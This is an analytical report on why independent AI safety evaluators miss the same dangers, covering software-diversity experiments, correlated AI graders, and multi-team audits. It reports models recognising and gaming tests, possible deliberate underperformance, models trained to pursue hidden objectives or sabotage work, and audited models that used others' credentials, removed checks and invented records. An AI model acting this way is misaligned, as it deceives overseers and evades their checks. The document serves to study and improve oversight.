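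People seldom know a method's weaknesses in enough detail to choose a second method that is strong where the first is weak. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in one set of data, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. A more realistic hope is to find methods whose weaknesses overlap only partly. Littlewood illustrates this with made-up figures for two types of hardware component. Both components in a pair of the same type would fail 9.1% or 7.6% of the time, depending on the type, compared with 6.6% for a mixed pair. If failures were independent, the figure would be 2.9%. When two different methods are equally good and only one needs to succeed, a mixed pair is on average at least as good as a matching one. With five evaluators and three such methods, Littlewood recommends spreading them as evenly as possible, so two-two-one is better than three-one-one.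 A law that requires a second evaluation should therefore probably require a different method as well as a different organisation.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of whether people who work separately make independent errors comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output is used. Some safety systems are stricter. Sweden's state railways, for example, used two programs to control signals in the Gothenburg area, and the lights turned red if the programs' results differed, much like the weakest-result rule. Predictions of very high reliability depended on the versions failing independently, but earlier experiments had either assumed this or not been designed to test it.

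*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 versions of a program for a hypothetical missile-defence system, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each version had to determine from up to 100 radar points whether 15 conditions held, then decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other, but they could use any reference books.

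Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out common mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Each case produced 241 results, and a program failed the case if any of them was wrong.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. In 1,255 cases at least two programs failed, and in two of those cases eight did.

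To test for independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more programs would fail on the same case if they failed independently. The prediction is about 127 such cases in a million, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a Shape of Code blog post that reworked the figures. The observed number was about ten times higher. It was 100.5 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

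The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all appeared in programs from both universities, so the programmers had not copied each other. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. The program written by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

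Some programs also failed on the same cases because of apparently unrelated mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, conclude that special cases can cause trouble in several parts of the problem. Two AI evaluators might likewise miss the same dangerous model for different reasons, so a regulator can't establish independence just by checking that their methods share no weakness.

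Even so, voting cut the average failure rate about 17-fold, from about 700 in a million for a single program to about 40 in a million for a majority of three. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, a majority of three would have failed only about once in a million, so most of the predicted improvement was lost. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three did considerably worse than some single programs.

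### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that the student participants had programmed casually and tested too little, that the task was too small to allow much diversity, and that their own, more disciplined experiments had found very few identical errors.

Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The students had tested their own programs before the 200-case check, which was only meant to ensure that the programs were fit for the experiment. The critics' main example was also a small program by industrial standards, and its specification left less room for diversity because it prescribed so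 much of the design. Most importantly, the critics had counted identical faults in the code, but independence concerns failures on the same inputs, which they had not tested. A NASA team that included one of the critics later tested this on 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and also rejected the hypothesis of independence.

The reply convincingly shows that the errors were correlated, but it is less informative about how large the correlation would be elsewhere. Bishop (1995) raises a better objection on this second point in *Review of Software Design Diversity*. The missile program contains many steps of the form "if any of these conditions is true". A mistake about one condition is hidden whenever another condition is true, so separate mistakes tend to surface on the same inputs. Bishop's analysis suggests that this alone could make coincident failures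 10 to 100 times more common than if failures were independent, and that the task may be close to a worst case.

Other experiments gave varied results. By Bishop's account, an average group of three from the NASA programs failed about a quarter as often as a single program. In a later flight-control experiment, whose programs were better and shared fewer faults, a group of three failed about a thirteenth as often. Another experiment took programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor and switched on their known faults in pairs. Some pairs caused far more coincident failures than would be expected if the failures were independent, and others caused far fewer. In one case, one program's only error was to output 1 when it should have output 0, and the other's was the reverse, so the two never failed together.

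In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the original experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial test. At least two programs failed in 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same inputs. The main reason was that programs drew the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

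Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. It was very good at removing unusual errors. No group of three failed more than 419 times, although the worst single program failed 10,469 times. But almost a third of the groups still failed, about 416 times each on average. This is close to the shared-blind-spot pattern, because voting removed nearly all errors except the one the programs had in common.

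### What carries over to AI evaluators

The main lesson from software also applies to AI evaluations. Some dangers are surely harder to find than others, so evaluators who work separately should be expected to miss some of the same ones. The tenfold excess of coincident failures does not apply, because the possible excess depends on how often each evaluator or program fails. When each program fails less than once in a thousand cases, failures can coincide hundreds of times more often than chance predicts. But if two evaluators each miss 20% of dangerous systems, the share they both miss can't exceed 20%, which is five times the 4% expected if their errors were independent.

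Programs also fail more predictably than evaluators. A program that gets an input wrong will normally get it wrong every time, whereas an evaluator might miss a danger with one prompt and find it with a slightly different one. This luck makes evaluators' errors more independent, which is a reason for some optimism, although a longer test would also reduce bad luck.

According to Bishop, the main source of common faults in most of the early software experiments was the specification that all the teams had received. In one reactor experiment, 10 of the 18 faults left after acceptance testing came from it. AI evaluators similarly share an agreed risk limit and a list of dangers to look for. If that list leaves out a danger, careful evaluators will all leave it out. The developer may also give every evaluator the same few days of access, the same model version and the same background documents,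 any of which can hide a danger from all of them.

Knight and Leveson could measure how often programs failed together because they had a reference program and a million test cases. Nobody has a million AI models whose true danger is known, and correlations measured among AI models that act as judges may not match those among human teams. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that software engineers must measure the dependence between versions rather than assume it. AI regulators will often have to set rules before anyone can measure the dependence between evaluators, so they should allow for a substantial correlation when they decide how much protection a second evaluation gives.

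### The effective number of evaluators

A common way to summarise correlation is the effective number of evaluators. Suppose that *n* evaluators each estimate the same quantity with the same error variance *σ*², and that every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

With *m* independent evaluators it would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number,

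$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With *r* = 0.4, two evaluators are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, three to 1.7, and ten to 2.2. The effective number never reaches 1/*r*, or 2.5, however many evaluators there are. In the earlier safety-score example, each score had a standard error of 5 points. Averaging three independent scores reduces this to 2.9 points, but averaging three scores with a correlation of 0.4 reduces it only to 3.9.

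The formula is useful when a regulator averages scores, because it describes the precision of the average. It can be badly misleading about the chance that every evaluator misses the same hazard. In the blind-spot example, the correlation between two evaluators' errors is 0.44, so averaging even an unlimited number of evaluators would be no more precise than averaging 2.25 independent ones. All of them would miss a danger 10% of the time, but treating them as 2.25 independent evaluators gives 0.2<sup>2.25</sup> = 2.7%. This shortcut can also overestimate the chance. If difficulty varies smoothly, ten evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 all miss 1.8% of dangerous systems, while the shortcut gives 3%.

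## Why do AI evaluators miss the same things?

Two evaluators that never speak to each other may still rely on the same developer documents, face the same limits on access and work from the same list of dangers. They may also share test questions, AI models that grade the answers and a pool of trained staff. Both are testing the same model, which may recognise that it is being tested, whoever runs the test. The evidence is strongest for AI graders, because researchers can compare thousands of their verdicts with known answers. The evidence for several of the other causes is only indirect.

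### Shared test questions

Evaluators use public benchmarks because good questions are expensive to write and a familiar test makes results comparable. But evaluators who use the same benchmark share its gaps, as SecureBio and OpenAI do with the virology questions they both use. They also share its mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at how 37 AI models answered MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. On one question they all chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. The test was at fault in at least some of these cases.

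A flawed answer key makes a capable model look slightly less capable to every evaluator who relies on it. This alone would rarely change a release decision, since even if all 160 answers were wrong, they would make up only about 1.3% of the test. Gaps in the test's coverage are more serious because they can cause evaluators to miss an entire hazard. A second evaluator can avoid these gaps by writing its own questions, preferably before looking at the public ones, and keeping them private.

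### Nine judges worth two

Many tests produce more text than people can read, so evaluators often have another AI model grade the answers. Two evaluators who use the same grader share its mistakes. An obvious remedy is to use graders from different companies, or to have a panel of them vote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of AI judges adds. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither. For instance, "A woman is asleep" contradicts "A woman is jogging". In AlphaNLI, they picked the better of two explanations. One hundred people had already labelled each item, so Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

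On MNLI, the individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. If they had made these errors independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Its actual accuracy was 72.0%, hardly better than the best single judge's 71.8%. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The last four judges added only 0.2 to that number. On the other two datasets, the vote did worse than the best judge, by 6.5 percentage points on SNLI and 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

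All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges unanimously chose the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If their errors had been independent, a unanimous label would have been wrong only about once in 5,000 times.

Eckhardt and Lee would predict some of this, since some items are harder than others. Kohli tried to allow for that by sorting the items by how much the human annotators disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with a finer sorting. But a sentence that is easy for people may be hard for every AI model, and sorting by human disagreement would not detect that. Difficulty could therefore still explain more of the shortfall, but the result does show that people's sense of which cases are hard is a poor guide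 to where AI graders will fail together.

Human judges seem to be less alike. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But Kohli drew ten labels for each item at random from the overall distribution of human answers, rather than following the same ten people across items. The estimate therefore accounts for some items being harder for people in general, but not for similarities between particular people, such as virologists who trained in the same laboratory. Teams of professional evaluators may well be more correlated than these figures suggest.

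### Why better ways of combining the votes did not help

Kohli also tried several replacements for the majority vote. Giving more weight to more accurate judges raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to only 72.2%, even though Kohli calculated the weights from items with known answers, which an evaluator would often lack. Dawid–Skene, which estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone, lowered accuracy to 70.7%. Across these three datasets and a fourth, in which judges chose the better of two AI answers, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weights designed to offset overlapping errors closed about a fifth of the gap on one dataset but made the panel less accurate on another.

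At least one of the nine judges was right on 949 of the 1,000 MNLI items. But each judge's weight was the same for every item, so the weighting could not favor whichever judge was right on a particular one, and several judges who shared a mistake would still outvote one who had avoided it. If one correct judge were enough, as when each evaluator can veto a release, the panel would have failed on 5.1% of the items, compared with an average of 32% for a single judge. That is a large improvement, though much worse than independence predicts. A veto rule would also cause many false alarms, because at least one judge was wrong on 71% of the items.

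Changing the judges' instructions did not help much either. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the correlation almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Does it help to use another company's model?

Using models from different companies helps a little. In Kohli's panel, the errors of two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for models from different companies. But the three pairs with the most similar errors were all from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

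*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference, from an experiment at Amazon. The judges, seven companies' models with three different prompts each, checked whether product descriptions supported claims such as "the colour is silver". The correlation between errors was 0.53 for the same model with two different prompts and 0.34 for models from different companies. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Even so, their majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Panels of three judges were right more often on average when they used three companies' models with one prompt each (91.8%) than when they used one model with three prompts (89.9%).

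This result is more encouraging than Kohli's, but it probably overstates the panel's accuracy, because the panel helped to set the labels it was graded against. For 89% of the products, the researchers accepted the label their software had generated because a majority of the panel agreed with it. An expert who checked 400 of these cases overturned 12, so the overstatement is unlikely to be huge. None of the 12 was among the 100 unanimous verdicts in the sample. Unanimous verdicts from AI graders are evidently more reliable on some tasks than on others.

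Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in more than 350 models. They measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. This happened 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with a third of the time by chance, and 42% of the time on another, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A regulator who tells every evaluator to use the best available grader may therefore make the graders more alike.

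Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the answer key for others. A judge gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, especially its own company's, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It gave too little credit to stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong. This second error matters for frontier evaluations because a new model may be better than any available grader. If the grader has no reliable answer key, every evaluator who uses it could underestimate what the new model can do, which would make a false pass more likely.

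Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared how well small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three leading models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) chose the better of two AI answers. The leading models were right 91–93% of the time on a general set of questions, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training, the correlation was 0.60. Their average accuracy on that dataset was 71%, and taking a majority vote lowered it to 68%.

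The figure is even higher for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

| Study | Judges | Task | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
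|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | Comparing sentences (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 7 models, 3 prompts each | Checking product data | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, 2 prompts each | Choosing the better answer | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models | Same, with safety data | 0.60 | 1.4 |
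| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Mixing strong and weak judges increased independence more than mixing judges from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of a leading model and those of a small one. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. On the safety data, this mixed panel's majority vote was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the six leading models alone. On the general questions, however, the three strongest judges did better by themselves, since weak judges also make many errors.

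### How far these results apply to safety verdicts

Kohli's judges compared sentences, and none of these studies assessed whether an AI system was safe to release. A safety evaluation involves choosing tests, eliciting the model's capabilities and interpreting the results, and graders are involved in only part of that. Two evaluators that use similar graders but different methods would probably make less correlated errors than the graders do. If the evaluators also share questions, documents and a list of dangers, the correlation could be higher.

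The highest figures may also be inflated by mistakes in the reference answers, which make good judges all appear wrong on the same items. Suppose that 4% of the reference answers in a two-way choice are wrong, and that each judge is actually right 96% of the time, with independent errors. Each judge would appear to be about 92% accurate, and the apparent correlation between their errors would be 0.46. A weaker judge, right two-thirds of the time, would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with these judges. This pattern resembles what Hossain and colleagues found on the general questions. They showed that deliberately corrupting up to 10% of the reference answers barely changed the correlation among their ten weaker judges, but the effect should be much larger among accurate judges.

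The leading models surely share some real errors, and a correlation between 0.3 and 0.6 seems a reasonable guess for AI graders from different companies. If two evaluators' verdicts were that correlated, a second evaluator with a veto would lower the false-pass rate in the running example from 20% to between 9% and 14%, instead of the 4% expected if their verdicts were independent. The cheapest way to reduce the overlap is probably to have people grade a random sample of the answers. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes the judges share. The problem doesn't arise when a computer can check the result, such as whether a cyberattack worked.

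### Access, information, threat models and staff

Limits on access can hide the same thing from every evaluator. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, got the older model on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on almost all its biology and cybersecurity questions. A third organisation with the same access would have learned no more about the model's knowledge of these subjects. These were mainly tests of usefulness, and safety evaluators can sometimes get a version that doesn't refuse. But requiring several evaluations would add little if only one evaluator had that version.

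Time limits can also cause evaluators to miss the same things. If a hazard takes three weeks to find, five evaluators with four days each will probably all miss it, even though they have 20 working days between them. It would be better to give one of them the full 20 days, or to let a later evaluator continue from where an earlier one stopped, though the later evaluation would then be less independent.

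Developers also supply some of the information evaluators rely on, as OpenAI did for METR. Any mistake in those figures would also have affected a second evaluator who used them. Evaluators could avoid this with little extra work by writing down a provisional verdict from their own tests before reading the developer's results. They could also re-run the developer's one or two most important tests.

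Threat models, which describe how an AI system might cause serious harm, may be the most important thing evaluators share, as the common specification was in the software experiments. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie deployment decisions to risk thresholds, and that evaluations inform judgements about these thresholds. An evaluator hired to judge whether a model has crossed a developer's threshold has accepted the developer's threat model, including any gaps in it.

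One remedy is to have an evaluator search for trouble without a fixed list. OpenAI does something like this with AI agents that use a lot of computing power to look for misbehaviour. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these audits found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks in their way and invented records without telling the user. OpenAI's fixed tests already cover some such misbehaviour, so it isn't clear how much of it was new. An outside evaluator that ran its own search, starting from its own list of dangers, would still be a better second check than one that repeated the fixed tests.

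The evidence on shared staff is the thinnest. Evaluators and developers do work closely together. For example, an Apollo Research employee and an OpenAI employee wrote *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). Such collaboration is useful, but it spreads the same ideas about what a good test looks like. Hiring from elsewhere in the field may not be enough, since students at two universities made the same mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment. People with different experience, such as a bank's fraud investigator or a hospital virologist, seem more likely to notice something new.

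### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It can affect every evaluator at once because it depends partly on the model, so changing the questions, the graders or the staff may not help.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of AI use came from tests and which from real users. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three companies' families of closed models, the newest model was the best at this. On some of the benchmarks, three leading models identified the records as tests more than 83% of the time. The models were asked directly, so these figures don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted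 or acts on the answer.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real tasks. According to Infobae, the models' written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 5% to 24% of the real ones. Written reasoning can understate how often models recognize a test. Anthropic says that its Claude Mythos 5 shows significant rates of evaluation awareness but does not always put it into words.

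Evaluation awareness seems to be growing and is not confined to one company. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Shared tests may make the problem worse. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model claiming to remember tasks it had seen before and attributing one to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The speaker did not know why this happened.

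If one in 20 dangerous systems recognised every test and behaved well in it, evaluators who only observed behaviour would pass at least 5% of dangerous systems, however many evaluators there were. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". It mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) because the model seemed to recognise the tests. Declining was more useful than a second passing verdict would have been, and a rule requiring several evaluations should let an evaluator return "no verdict" without counting it as a pass.

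But recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse in the tests than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference by itself, but results depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models that guessed the purpose correctly succeeded 61% of the time, and those that guessed the opposite purpose succeeded 23% of the time. Recognizing a test can therefore cause false alarms as well as false passes, and evaluators whose tests give a model different impressions may not all err in the same direction. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and six models from one developer are a small sample.

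Developers largely accept that this weakens their own assessments. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). It also raises the possibility that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities and so falsely pass the evaluations that matter most. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

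OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* partly defends the tests. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models. But a release decision depends on whether a model's risk is below a limit, which a ranking can't show. If every model's score is off by 10 to 37 points, even the best model could be above the limit.

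More realistic tests help for a while, but OpenAI warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obvious to the next. A second evaluator would add more by using a different kind of evidence. The evaluator could examine the model's internal workings. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. Such work requires access that outside evaluators often lack. The evaluator could also study anonymised records of real use, as OpenAI does alongside its fixed tests and automated audits. For a new model, these records can come only from use inside the company or from a limited early release, so an evaluator who needs them can't finish before anyone has used the model.

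## What happened when several teams tested the same AI model?

In a few cases, two or more teams have tested the same AI model for the same risk. These cases are the most direct evidence on whether a second evaluation finds what the first missed. In some, researchers had deliberately given the model a flaw, so they knew what the teams should find. In the others, nobody knew how dangerous the model was, so the results show only how far the teams agreed.

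### Four teams and a planted flaw

In March 2025, Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret objective. Developers often train models using a reward model, a second AI system that scores the answers, and reward models make systematic mistakes. The researchers taught their model about a list of supposed mistakes and trained it to exploit them. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models gave such recipes higher scores.

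Four teams then had up to three days to work out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three of the teams had the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and its training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, much as a paying customer can, did not.

The teams tested only one model with one flaw, so the result doesn't show that evaluators miss a quarter of hidden flaws. The fourth team, which missed the flaw, had the least access, and a second team with the same access might well have missed it too. The fourth team may also have been less skilled or less lucky, but the result at least suggests that a regulator should decide what evaluators can see before deciding how many to require.

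The experiment's main advantage is that researchers planted the flaw, so they can count how many teams missed it. When every evaluator passes an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the model is safe or they all missed something. Counting false alarms also requires testing some models without a planted flaw. The method's weakness is that researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, which may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident.

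### Replacing the teams with AI auditors

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh as often as needed, so Anthropic researchers gave them the same model in a follow-up study, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

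This is a big improvement, but a smaller one than independent errors would have produced. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, produce at least one success 43% of the time. The "many" agents were therefore equivalent to about four independent ones, assuming the combining step always recognised a correct answer. If it sometimes rejected correct answers, the agents' errors may have overlapped less than this suggests.

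The researchers also built an agent that searches broadly for bad behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. A reader commented on the post that the agents had missed deliberately poor research and code written to cheat on tests, which are among the more dangerous flaws. If dangerous flaws tend to be harder to find, an average detection rate overstates how much protection an evaluation provides.

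*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) expanded the game from one flaw to 14, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers made four versions of each flawed model, using different training methods, and trained all 56 models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the flaw, succeeding if any was right.

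With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The researchers also gave it transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that holds long test conversations. This lowered the overall success rate to 30.9%, but the effect varied by flaw. With Petri, the investigator identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. It identified a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, down from 60.

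These figures show how much a different method can add. Suppose that half of all flawed models have the first of these two flaws and half have the second, and that two runs make independent errors when they examine the same kind of flaw. A single run with either method misses about 40% of the flawed models. Two chat runs together miss 27%, while one chat run and one Petri run together miss only 15%. Adding Petri to an existing chat evaluation would therefore help much more than repeating the chat. Littlewood and Miller's analysis of software predicts this pattern for methods with different weaknesses. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two flaws because the contrast was so clear, so the usual gain is probably smaller.

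More access did not reliably help the investigator. On the models easiest to audit, tools for looking inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they helped little or not at all on the harder ones. One such tool, which pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The best tool used a second AI model to write many varied prompts for the target, and reached a success rate of 58%.

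This seems to conflict with the four-team experiment and the 2025 follow-up, in which tools for looking inside the model and searching its training data were crucial to winning. One likely explanation is that none of the tools Sheshadri and colleagues compared searched the training data. Another is that their investigator, a fairly small model, often failed to use or interpret the useful evidence its tools produced. Access probably helps only evaluators who have the skill and time to use it.

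### A game that also counted false alarms

All 56 AuditBench models had a flaw, and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the benchmark barely measures false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included harmless models. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher then had two hours to judge from the auditor's results which models were saboteurs.

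The researcher classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the others. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

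The human review caught two saboteurs that would otherwise have passed, although it relied on the automated auditor's transcripts and so was not an independent second evaluation. Letting a second evaluator read the first one's raw transcripts may therefore prevent some false passes with little extra work, but it would not expose a danger that never came up in the conversations. The researcher also missed that having one saboteur continue a text in a voice other than the assistant's made it announce its plans.

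Five models are too few to give reliable error rates. An audit that missed each saboteur 63% of the time would still catch all three about once in 20 games. The saboteurs also did not try to hide, and the researcher worked for Anthropic and normally played a similar role in its audits. But the two harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out than in a real audit.

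### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its outer safety filters for the other. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise, which compared four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI tested those two Claude models in return. The companies showed each other their results before publishing them on 27 August.

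Anthropic used two automated auditors, which gave different impressions of o3. The first, based on Claude Opus 4, held long conversations in elaborate invented settings, where o3 often behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. The second, based on Claude Sonnet 4, chose its own topics and mostly tried short exchanges. Its 50 investigations of each model showed no advantage for o3 over the Claude 4 models. The auditors differed in the model behind them, the style of conversation and the grader, so it's unclear which difference mattered. But a regulator who saw only one auditor's results would have got a different idea of how o3 compared with Claude depending on which auditor it was.

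Another problem was that Anthropic had designed its text-only tool-use system with Claude in mind, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with it in about 6% of all conversations. In a separate test of whether models could secretly sabotage a task, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of this gap to their own set-up, which discarded a model's private reasoning between turns. An outside evaluator can therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is by running it badly. The developer is less likely to make this mistake because it knows how to get the best out of its model.

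OpenAI (2025) tested 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguises each, and its automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. Staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that the grader's mistakes caused most of the gap. In one case, a landlord who despised babies, old people and disabled people asked how to turn them away. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and mentioned the law against discrimination, but the grader marked this as a failure because it wasn't a blunt refusal. But manual review also confirmed that the Claude models sometimes answered a harmful question if it asked how people had done something in the past.

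OpenAI and Anthropic both found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than o3. OpenAI had already found that its reasoning models did better, and it reported that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched problems it was working on. Some of the outside tests, however, covered unusual subjects such as whistleblowing.

In the exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic both tested for deception, but only OpenAI produced usable measurements, so the results could not be compared. OpenAI found the lowest rates of scheming in o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off. Anthropic published no scores because its auditor had trouble setting up the complicated scenarios and its grader had trouble following them.

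### Governments test the same models

The international network of government institutes held three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The second, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), examined safeguards in languages including Cantonese and Telugu. The third tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two models handled 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud, and others tested whether it would leak private information. To pass, an agent usually had to refuse a harmful request or do a harmless task safely.

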